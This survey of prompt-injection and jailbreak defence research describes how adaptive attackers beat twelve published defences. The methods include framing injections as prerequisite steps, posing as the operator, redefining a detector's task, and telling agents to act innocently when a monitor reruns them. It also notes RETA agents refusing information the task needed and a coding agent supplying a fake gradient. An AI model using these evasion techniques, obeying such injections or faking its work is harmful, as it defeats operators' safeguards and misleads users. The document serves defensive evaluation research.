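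## October 2025 to 2026: language-model defences retested by adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published a larger test than Zhan and colleagues had, covering jailbreaks as well as prompt injections. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. They presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026. The team of fourteen came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and included Carlini and Tramèr, who had spent years breaking image defences.

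### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The twelve defences work in four ways.

- **Prompting defences** add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text, for example with special delimiters, so that the model will not obey instructions in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that an optimisation program has tuned to block harmful requests.
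- **Trained defences** (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
- **Filters** (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate models that block suspicious text.
- **Secret checks** (Data Sentinel and MELON) run a hidden test that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

All the attackers followed the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring the results and using the best ones to write the next. The gradient attacker was GCG, which Nasr and colleagues used only against RPO.

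The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It made five attempts per session, over 32 sessions per test case, and received the defended system's answer and a score after each attempt. Training then adjusted its weights to make successful attacks more likely. The scores depended partly on the probability that the target model gave to the attacker's desired text, so the attack required access to those probabilities as well as the visible answers.

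The search attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, and a second language model rated each result from 1 to 10. The attacker could send up to 800 queries for each of 80 AgentDojo cases. When the target had a filter, the attacker also received the filter's confidence score. The fourth kind of attacker was a group of people in an online competition.

Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand. The table gives the automated results for eleven defences. They tested the filters with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, and MELON with Llama-3.3-70B.

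| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% | search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% | search |
| RPO | – | 98% | reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | – | 100% | reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | – | 100% | reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | search |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | search |
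| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | search |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | search |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | search |
| MELON | 23% | 76%, then 95% | search |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, had reported missing almost no attacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it every time and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing these figures across defences, because they evaluated each defence on its original test, and those tests differ. For example, StruQ only had to stop the model from printing a chosen phrase, while MetaSecAlign had to stop an agent from misusing its tools. The table therefore can't be used to rank PIGuard above StruQ.

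The study also left out defences that make an agent plan its actions before it reads any outside text, such as AgentDojo's tool filter and a system called CaMeL. Most of the chosen attacks could not have succeeded against an agent that plans this way. The result covers only the twelve selected defences and leaves open how well this design works.

### Why each kind of defence failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching both try to keep the model on the user's task. The successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before starting the user's task. A reminder of the user's request therefore gave the agent no reason to refuse, and agents often followed the injected text even when it was marked as untrusted. RPO's protective passage was tuned on existing attacks and did not stop new ones.

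The trained defences had a similar weakness. They had been trained on attacks made by fixed rules and some optimisation, and the reinforcement-learning attacker found wordings outside that set, often by posing as the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image networks trained on precomputed adversarial examples, which also failed against new attacks. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training held up better because it computes new examples against the current network throughout training.

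To beat a filter, an attacker has to fool both the filter and the agent with the same text, much as Carlini and Wagner had to fool both a classifier and its detector in 2017. Many successful injections read like routine office notices, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block many genuine notices. Two of the filters, Protect AI and PIGuard, were already too strict to be practical. With either one, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 per cent of user tasks, down from 74 per cent.

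Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from that instruction, and the defence rejects the text. The attack got past this check by redefining the agent's task instead of replacing it. An agent asked to judge whether a message was positive or negative instead sorted messages into spam and normal mail, while the detector still repeated the secret word.

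MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs make the same tool calls, an injection has probably caused them. The search attacker had no information about this design and still succeeded in 76 per cent of cases, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. Once it was given MELON's paper and code, it wrote injections that told the agent to behave innocently when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent. This 19-point rise is the study's clearest measure of how much knowing the design helps an attacker.

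### What the static scores had measured

The jump from 1 to above 95 per cent makes the static test look worse than it was. The next table compares AgentDojo's standard injection template with the search attack on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
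| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the template's success rate only from 30 to 28 per cent, which already suggested that the defence did almost nothing. The 1 per cent figure comes from running the agent on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such templates, where the rate was only 5 per cent without Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini the template never worked, even with no defence, so it could not be used to tell a good defence from a useless one.

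Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences made agents no more robust than having no defence. The same table supports this for Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini the search succeeded in about 22 fewer of the 80 cases when Spotlighting was on. They expect that running several searches in parallel would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested, and their search results varied a lot between runs. Spotlighting may still give some protection against an attack of this size.

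### People against the search program

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered 20,000 dollars in prizes. Each of its 40 challenges combined one user task with one attacker's goal from AgentDojo. Contestants wrote text for the agent to read, watched its reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, so contestants had a reason to keep looking for shorter attacks. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

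At least one contestant beat each challenge. Contestants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Most individual attempts failed, but the success rate is a poor measure of a defence. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8 per cent of attempts succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7 per cent with it. Spotlighting is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much, and the two challenges may have attracted people of different skill.

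The contestants and the search program both attacked the same 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69 per cent of them within 800 queries, and the contestants collectively succeeded in all 29. However, this compares a crowd with a single run of the program. Of the three contestants who each tried all 29 alone, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the program. The program would probably also have done better with several independent runs. So a crowd finds attacks that one automated search misses, which matters because anyone may attack a public system.

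### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker has plenty of computing power and, in most tests, detailed feedback. A defender could reply that few real attackers have either.

Computing power hardly mattered for the search attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the medians ranged from 38 to 110. These figures exclude failed searches, but in most cases queries beyond the first 100 or 200 helped little. The reinforcement-learning attacks used far more computing power, so the objection is stronger for Circuit Breakers, StruQ, RPO and Data Sentinel.

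The objection about feedback is stronger. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page doesn't see the agent's reasoning or the filter's confidence score. An attacker can often practise beforehand by buying access to the same product or downloading the same filter, though this is harder if the operator keeps its combination of defences private. The study did not measure how much the attacks weaken without detailed feedback, so its success rates for the filters apply to attackers who can practise first.

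Attack success also depends on the number of attempts. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent under adaptive injections. The attacks succeeded in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63.0 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded at least once in 99 per cent of cases, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Limiting an attacker to a few attempts gives real protection, but this is difficult when the attacker can plant text in many places.

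### Measuring the gap on small models

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) compares static and adaptive attacks on seven defences. The tests used AgentDojo with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They included five static templates and six adaptive attacks that search or learn from the target's behaviour. The table gives the highest success rate in each group of attacks.

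| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, static | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |
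| Average | 21.7% | 41.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |

The average gap between static and adaptive results is 20.1 percentage points on Qwen and 11.5 on Llama, or 15.8 overall. It is largest for defences that did well in the static test, so choosing a defence by its static score would favour those with the least reliable scores. PIGuard came second on Qwen against templates, but adaptive attacks broke it in half the cases, close to the 57.5 per cent for an agent with no defence. Prompt Sandwiching had a mediocre static score, which hardly changed under adaptive attack.

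The size of the gap is uncertain because the two columns come from different sets of test cases. He and colleagues ran the static attacks on 420 cases but could run the adaptive ones on only 40, which they chose because the undefended agent was already vulnerable in those cases. This choice probably widens the gap. On the other hand, these attackers had fewer queries than the 800 that Nasr and colleagues allowed, and small models often fail at any task, including one set by an attacker. The undefended Llama agent completed only 48.5 per cent of ordinary user tasks.

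The gap also depends mainly on one of the six adaptive attacks, a genetic search modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues, which did much better than the rest. Most of the six were not very strong. Against the undefended Qwen agent, they averaged 32.1 per cent, slightly below the templates' 33.3, even though they ran on the more vulnerable cases.

### A defence trained on varied attacks

He and colleagues also proposed a defence called RETA, for reasoning-enabled task alignment. It trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action follows from the user's request, because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change that request.

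The training has two stages. First, a language model learns to attack the undefended agent. It earns a reward for each success and another for using a strategy not covered by earlier attacks, which stops it from repeating the same one. Then the agent trains on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for ignoring the injection, completing the user's task and reasoning correctly about whether its actions fit the request.

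On average, the six adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA 2.92 per cent of the time on Qwen and 3.75 per cent on Llama, compared with 12.5 and 5.0 per cent against MetaSecAlign, the best of the older defences. The strongest attack succeeded in three of the 40 cases on Qwen. But under attack, the Qwen agent completed only 55.8 per cent of user tasks with RETA, compared with 69.2 per cent with MetaSecAlign, partly because it sometimes refused to use information that the task required. In some failures, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out.

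Only RETA's inventors seem to have published tests of it, and there are reasons to expect a determined attacker to do better. Its training attacks target the undefended agent and do not change as the defended one improves. In this respect RETA resembles the trained defences that failed in 2025 more than it resembles the method of Mądry and colleagues, although its attacks are more varied. The genetic search was also given only a general description of what an attacker can observe, and nothing about how RETA works. Learning MELON's design had raised attackers' success rate against it by 19 points.

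Some of the low rates may also come from attackers that never began to learn. A reinforcement-learning attacker improves by comparing successes with failures, so it learns nothing if every early attempt fails. Two of the three learning attacks on RETA broke none of the 40 Qwen cases. *RAISED* (2026), which proposed another trained defence in October, reports this problem with the third, PISmith, whose reward stayed at exactly zero for most combinations of model and defence. *RAISED* doesn't count these runs as evidence of robustness and claims only that its defence resists static attacks.

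### Claude Opus 4.8 and the Fable models

Developers' own safety training is a defence too. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June with 7,826 harmful requests, and later added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five language models from different companies classified the answer as harmful. This panel was much stricter than the single judge used during the attacks, and rejected 40 to 46 per cent of the tree-search successes that the judge had reported against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

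| Attack | Learns from refusals | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored transformations | no | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| Persuasive rewording | no | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR, on some of the requests | yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| TAP, a tree search | yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The stored transformations are six fixed ways of disguising a request, such as encoding it, splitting it up or wrapping it in a role-play. They succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5, so together they broke at most 1.0 and 0.2 per cent of the requests. Measured per request, tree search was at least 8 times as successful on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times on Fable 5. The success rates per attempt give larger ratios, 50 and almost 140, because they count each transformation of a request as a separate attempt but an entire tree search, with many prompts, as one.

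Fable 5 did better partly because it left more prompts unanswered. It gave no reply to 44 per cent of the tree-search and persuasion prompts, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at almost the same rate on both models, 9.7 and 10.1 per cent.

Fable 5.1 was much easier to persuade than the model it replaced. Franco attacked it with a different language model from the one he used against its predecessor, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but he considers the direction reliable. A good score for one version of a model is therefore weak evidence that the next version will also score well.

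PAIR and TAP are the same algorithms that HarmBench used in 2024, and nobody had redesigned them for these models. Andriushchenko and colleagues had shown how much an attack's success rate can rise when it is designed for a particular model, so Franco's rates are probably well below what a skilled attacker would achieve.

### Checks outside the model

The defences that did best in 2026 don't depend on a language model recognising an attack. In one design, an ordinary program checks every action the agent tries to take against a list of what the task permits. If an injection gets the agent to try to send money and the task doesn't permit it, the program blocks the transfer.

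Narisetty and colleagues pointed out in June that researchers had tested these defences, like the twelve that failed, mostly with static attacks. They then attacked one of the defences, Progent, on an agent running Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack written with knowledge of the defence succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. They describe this as a single small test with a weak model and one hand-written template, and a stronger search might find a more successful attack.

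In April, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) had reported a similar result for an agent that tried to make models reveal secrets. The agent revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds and eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The defence that held was a filter in ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The task suited such a filter because an operator usually knows which secrets to look for. Writing one that recognises every harmful answer to a jailbreak would be much harder.

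### Stronger attackers by late 2026

By November the attacks that had broken the 2025 defences were becoming less effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes most earlier attacks of this kind, which use a language model to rewrite injections, as no longer working on leading models. Injections from a public competition, the Gray Swan Arena, also succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But the test reused injections that people had written earlier, so the low rate doesn't show that the same people would fail if they tried again.

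Kurakin and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes three researchers from the 2025 study, built a stronger attacker from AI agents working in teams that share notes and a ranking of the best injections so far. They tested it on 100 new scenarios in which the attacker's goal is an action unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's pulse while the target agent books a tutor. These actions are harmless, so a model can't pass the test just by recognising that an action is dangerous.

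The injections still worked, even on models that earlier tests had rated as robust, and every model resisted less when the attacking agents were more capable. These results don't directly measure harm, because a model that follows a harmless instruction might refuse a dangerous one. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to an attack. For example, ransomware lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals, and each of those steps is routine. Kurakin and colleagues also tested Gemini without the additional protections that Google places around it.

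Other researchers cannot easily repeat such tests on new models, because most teams keep their attack programs private to prevent misuse. Siren, the only adaptive attacker with public code that Kurakin and colleagues could find, rarely succeeded even on the previous generation of models.

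## 2021 to 2026: tests that search for new attacks

Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Since then, several groups have automated parts of the work, so that a standard test can produce a different attack for each defence. Others have written standard checks that show when an attack was too weak to give a meaningful result.

### A search over attack programs

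Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences using only parts of earlier attacks, so a program could try many combinations of such parts and keep the best. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) built such a program for image classifiers, Adaptive AutoAttack (A³), and described it in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*.

The tool chooses an attack, a loss and, where it helps, a change to the network. The eight available attacks include PGD, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, with settings such as the number of steps and whether to average over random draws (EOT). The loss can push the image towards any wrong class or a chosen one, or make the image's logits match those of a normal image from another class. To get around gradient masking, the tool can remove a layer or replace it with a smoother substitute on the backward pass, as BPDA does. An altered image counts as a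 success only if the original network also misclassifies it.

There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the search runs in stages.

1. Try each possible change to the network with one standard attack, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and keep the best version.
2. Try 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images. A statistical model proposes each new combination based on how well the earlier ones did.
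3. Test the best 16 on 200 images and the best 4 of those on 400, then keep the winner.
4. Set aside the images that this attack breaks, and repeat stages 2 and 3 on the rest until there are three attacks.

Because of the last stage, the tool chooses its second attack for what it adds to the first.

Yao and his co-authors compared the tool with AutoAttack on 24 CIFAR-10 defences. To keep the comparison fair, they added BPDA to AutoAttack for defences with non-differentiable parts. On ten of the defences, the search lowered robust accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more than AutoAttack did.

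| Defence | AutoAttack | Automatic search | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues | 62.80% | 62.79% | 761 minutes |
| Feature scattering, Zhang and Wang | 36.74% | 37.11% | 726 minutes |
| k-Winners Take All with adversarial training | 64.91% | 63.56% | 179 minutes |
| The same, with a higher time limit | 64.91% | 17.70% | 1,548 minutes |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues, three attacks | 77.64% | 39.54% | 296 minutes |
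| The same, eight attacks | 77.64% | 26.87% | 659 minutes |

On five adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, the search's estimate never differed from AutoAttack's by more than 0.08 points, and on one network the search did slightly worse. AutoAttack's estimates for these networks were probably already close to correct. But Yao and colleagues point out that the attacks the search found for them were all variations of Auto-PGD, so the two methods may also miss the same attacks.

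The two k-Winners Take All rows describe the same network at a radius of 4/255. With the usual limit of at most three seconds per image for each attack, the search seemed to confirm AutoAttack's score. When the limit was raised to 30 seconds, the search found adversarial examples for another 46 per cent of the images. The result of an automatic search therefore depends on how much computation the evaluator allows.

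The tool sometimes came close to the work of experts. Stutz and colleagues had attacked their own detector by hand and reported 36.9 per cent, or 31.6 with black-box attacks added. The search reached 26.87. An adversarially trained k-Winners Take All network at the usual radius had fallen to 0.16 per cent under NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores. When Yao and his co-authors removed NES from the list of parts, the search found another combination that left 2.31 per cent. Against a detector by Hu and colleagues, the search left 3.07 per cent, compared with zero for the attack that experts had designed. It used a weak form of PGD, and the detector missed the resulting images because the classifier was not overconfident about them.

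These results weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, at least for defences that fail against a new combination of existing parts. Yao and his co-authors still leave the invention of new parts to experts. The user also has to define success correctly. For example, running the search on DUCAT, the defence with decoy classes, with AutoAttack's rule for success would have directed it at the wrong goal.

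### AutoAE's greedy rule

Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated a smaller job, which is choosing the attacks in a suite and the number of steps each one gets. Their method, AutoAE, starts with an empty suite and keeps adding whichever attack brings the greatest gain per step:

$$(a^*, t^*) = \arg\max_{(a,\,t)} \frac{Q(E + (a,t)) - Q(E)}{t}$$

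Here $E$ is the suite so far, $Q(E)$ is the share of images it breaks, and $(a,t)$ is attack $a$ run for $t$ steps. AutoAE stops when no attack would increase $Q(E)$ or when adding another would exceed the suite's step limit.

Take three invented attacks and 1,000 images.

| Attack | Steps | Images broken alone | Gain per step, first choice | New images after B | Gain per step, second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
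| A | 100 | 500 | 5 | 200 | 2 |
| B | 60 | 360 | 6 | – | – |
| C | 50 | 200 | 4 | 150 | 3 |

AutoAE chooses attack B first, then attack C. Attack A is the strongest alone, but B has already broken most of the images A can break.

Liu and his co-authors proved that the suite breaks at least $1 - 1/e$ (about 63 per cent) as many images as the best possible suite with the same number of steps. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that an attack never adds more to a larger suite than it would have added to a smaller one. The guarantee covers only the network and images used to build the suite. It compares the suite only with others made from the same list of attacks, so it does not cover attacks missing from that list.

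They built one suite for l-infinity changes and one for l2 changes, using two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that ranked only 49th and 14th in their tables. The l-infinity suite contained four attacks. They then ran the suites unchanged on 45 leading defences from RobustBench, and in 29 cases found a lower robust accuracy than any then known.

Most of the improvements lowered measured robust accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Liu and colleagues reported 66.53 per cent for the top l-infinity CIFAR-10 network of the time. RobustBench still listed 66.56 per cent in April 2026, a difference of three images. The largest drop, from 67.68 to 64.40 per cent on an l2 network by Rice and colleagues, is so unlike the others that someone should check it independently.

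AutoAE automates building a suite but does not adapt it to each defence. Its two suites are fixed, so they can go stale as AutoAttack can. Rebuilding the suite for every new defence would make the test more adaptive, but the scores would then come from different attacks.

### Planting adversarial examples to test the attack

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed the binarization test, which checks whether an attack is strong enough to support a claim of robustness. The evaluator changes the defended network so that every image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then checks whether the attack finds one.

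1. Make random altered copies of a test image, some well inside the permitted ball and some on its edge.
2. Run them through the defended network without its last layer, which gives a list of internal features for each copy.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inner copies and the other for the copies on the edge. Skip the image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
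4. Run the original attack on the new network.

Every copy on the edge is now an adversarial example, because it is within the limit and the network puts it in a different class from the original. An adequate attack should therefore succeed on nearly every image. The evaluator also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random sampling does as well as the attack, the test was too easy to judge the attack by. The evaluator scales the new layer's logits to match the old ones, so the attack runs into the same numerical problems as before.

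Zimmermann and his co-authors applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann's team then broke the other two. Stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. Zhang and colleagues later used the same idea to check the original evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere".

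Detectors need two versions of the test. In the ordinary version, the detector accepts the planted examples. A weak attack could pass this version while ignoring the detector, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the changed task. In the inverted version, the attack must find planted examples that the detector rejects, so an attack that ignores the detector will probably fail.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to a mathematical proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding an error in one line, without proving that the theorem is false. Similarly, a reviewer could reject a robustness claim because the attack used to support it failed the test, without breaking the defence. This takes much less skill than designing a new attack.

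Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the new network has a simple last layer and only two classes. If a defence's last layer or output rule blocks the attack, the test may remove that obstacle. Zimmermann and his co-authors say that defences with unusual final stages need their own versions of the test, which may be hard to build.

### Signs of a failed attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) instead monitored the attack as it ran. Their paper, *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defines six numerical warning signs that a gradient-based attack is failing, each with a remedy.

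| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | a non-differentiable part or a rounding error | BPDA |
| The loss differs by 10 per cent or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | random or noisy gradients | averaging the loss over several draws |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that isn't one | an error in the attack program | return the best image found |
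| The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | the attack stopped too early | more steps or larger ones |
| The altered image fools a substitute network but not the real one | the attack ignores part of the defence | a better loss or substitute |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | the search is stuck in a flat region | a different loss |

For the fourth sign, "noticeably" means at least 1 per cent of the total improvement. If the best loss has fallen from 3.0 to 1.0 over the whole attack, and 0.1 of that fall came in the last ten steps, those steps account for 5 per cent of the improvement, so the attack needs to run longer.

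The error behind the third sign had affected many earlier evaluations. Pintor and her co-authors found it in the PGD implementations of all four of the most widely used attack libraries. AutoAttack can return unaltered images, a related problem that misled evaluators of test-time defences.

A program can detect all six problems, but applying the last two remedies still requires someone who understands the defence. Pintor and colleagues also warn that an attack can show none of these problems and still be too weak, just as software can pass its tests and still have bugs.

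These checks could standardise adaptive testing without using the same attack on every defence. Evaluators could use whatever attack they liked, as long as it passed the checks.

### AutoAdvExBench: can an AI agent break a defence?

If language models could design adaptive attacks, evaluators could get a new attack for every defence with little effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how close AI agents were to doing this. The agent receives the source code of an image defence, a working version of the defended classifier, 1,000 images, and a limit on how much it may change each one. It may also receive the paper describing the defence. It has to write an attack and return altered versions of all the images, and a program then measures the defence's accuracy on them.

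The benchmark contains 75 defences. Carlini and his co-authors began with 612,495 papers from ten years and used software and manual checks to narrow these to 211 that proposed diverse defences and had public code. They could get only 46 to work. The others usually failed because the software was outdated or the instructions were missing. Those 46 papers supplied 51 real implementations. The other 24 defences came from a Google course on evaluating robustness, whose designers had rewritten published defences to be as simple and clear as possible.

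The preferred result is a curve of each defence's remaining accuracy, sorted from lowest to highest. The benchmark also has two summary figures.

- The average robust accuracy over all defences. An agent that returns the images unaltered scores 85.8 per cent, so only the drop below that figure is the agent's work.
- The number of defences broken, meaning that the attack at least halves the accuracy on ordinary images. An attack that lowers a defence from 90 to 50 per cent therefore improves the average, but doesn't count as a break.

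General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and his co-authors then built a specialised agent that works in four stages. It gets the classifier running as a function that takes an image as input, makes that function differentiable, runs the single-step fast gradient sign method, and extends that attack to PGD. The table shows for how many of the 51 real defences the agent completed each stage, and the average accuracy after the final attack.

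| Model behind the agent | Classifier runs | Usable gradients | Single-step attack works | PGD works | Average accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (images unaltered) | – | – | – | – | 85.8% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

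Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real code, breaking 11 of the 51 defences, and it broke 13 of the 24 tidy ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the tidy defences but only 6 or 9 of the real ones (the paper gives both figures). A test on tidy code alone would have ranked the two models in the wrong order for the work that researchers do.

The best agent failed most often at the first stage, before any attack began, when it could not turn 20 of the 51 defences into a function that takes an image and returns class probabilities. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

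Skill in adaptive attacks matters most at the later stages, and the agents had little of it. When a defence masked its gradients, the best agent never found the right fix. One agent, required to provide a gradient, wrote one unrelated to the classifier's loss. The agents therefore succeeded mostly by getting PGD to run on unfamiliar code, which is useful, but PGD is a standard attack.

The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. Later scores will also need careful reading, because researchers had already published attacks on some of the defences and an agent could have learned them in training. This mattered little in 2025, because even giving the agent the published attack did not improve its results much. But a more capable agent might reproduce the published attack,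 which would be weak evidence that it could break a new defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with new defences as people publish them.

### Fifteen rounds against a model that forgets

For language models, an automatic attacker can rewrite its text after each failure, as PAIR and the search by Nasr and colleagues do. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) builds a benchmark around this process. Each of its 21 scenarios has a task for the defending model, text that the attacker controls, and a program that checks the answer. In one scenario, the defender summarises the reviews of a scientific paper that should be rejected, and the attacker writes the rebuttal to try to get it accepted. In another, the defender is a coding assistant whose input includes a previous user's password.

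The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the checking program. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, with five battles for every scenario and pair of models, or 945 in all. The table shows how often attackers had succeeded by a given round.

| Rounds counted | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
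|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

These models would have seemed almost immune if the test had scored only the first attempt. Success rates were still rising at round 15, where Jain and her co-authors stopped to save computation.

More attempts do not explain the whole rise. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their history won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that had 15 attempts but could not see it won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to be chance.

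Jain and her co-authors then took the inputs from 62 successful battles and replayed them unchanged. The inputs worked in 67.2 per cent of trials against the model they had originally beaten, since a model doesn't always answer the same text in the same way. Against the other two models, they worked in only 11.8 per cent. The rate also depended on the direction of transfer. Inputs that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while inputs that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Most attacks in a fixed set built from these inputs would therefore fail on a different model, even if an attacker could still break that model with new ones.

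### How the attacker changes the score

The success rates also depend on which model attacks, as the next table shows for all 15 rounds.

| Attacker | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini look equally robust when GPT-5.4 is the attacker, but Gemini is more than three times as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 when Gemini is the attacker. Some of the variation may come from attackers refusing to write certain attacks, which Jain and her co-authors list as a limitation of the method. Using all three attackers produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as using the best one alone, but took three times as many battles.

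The results also depend on what counts as a successful attack. Under the main rule, attacks succeed slightly less often against Opus than against GPT-5.4. A broader rule also counts protected text that the model repeats while refusing or quoting. It raises the rates to 15.2 per cent for Opus, 10.8 for GPT-5.4 and 22.2 for Gemini, so Opus does worse than GPT-5.4. Jain and colleagues report different rates again, of 8.3, 11.1 and 19.0 per cent, in the abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

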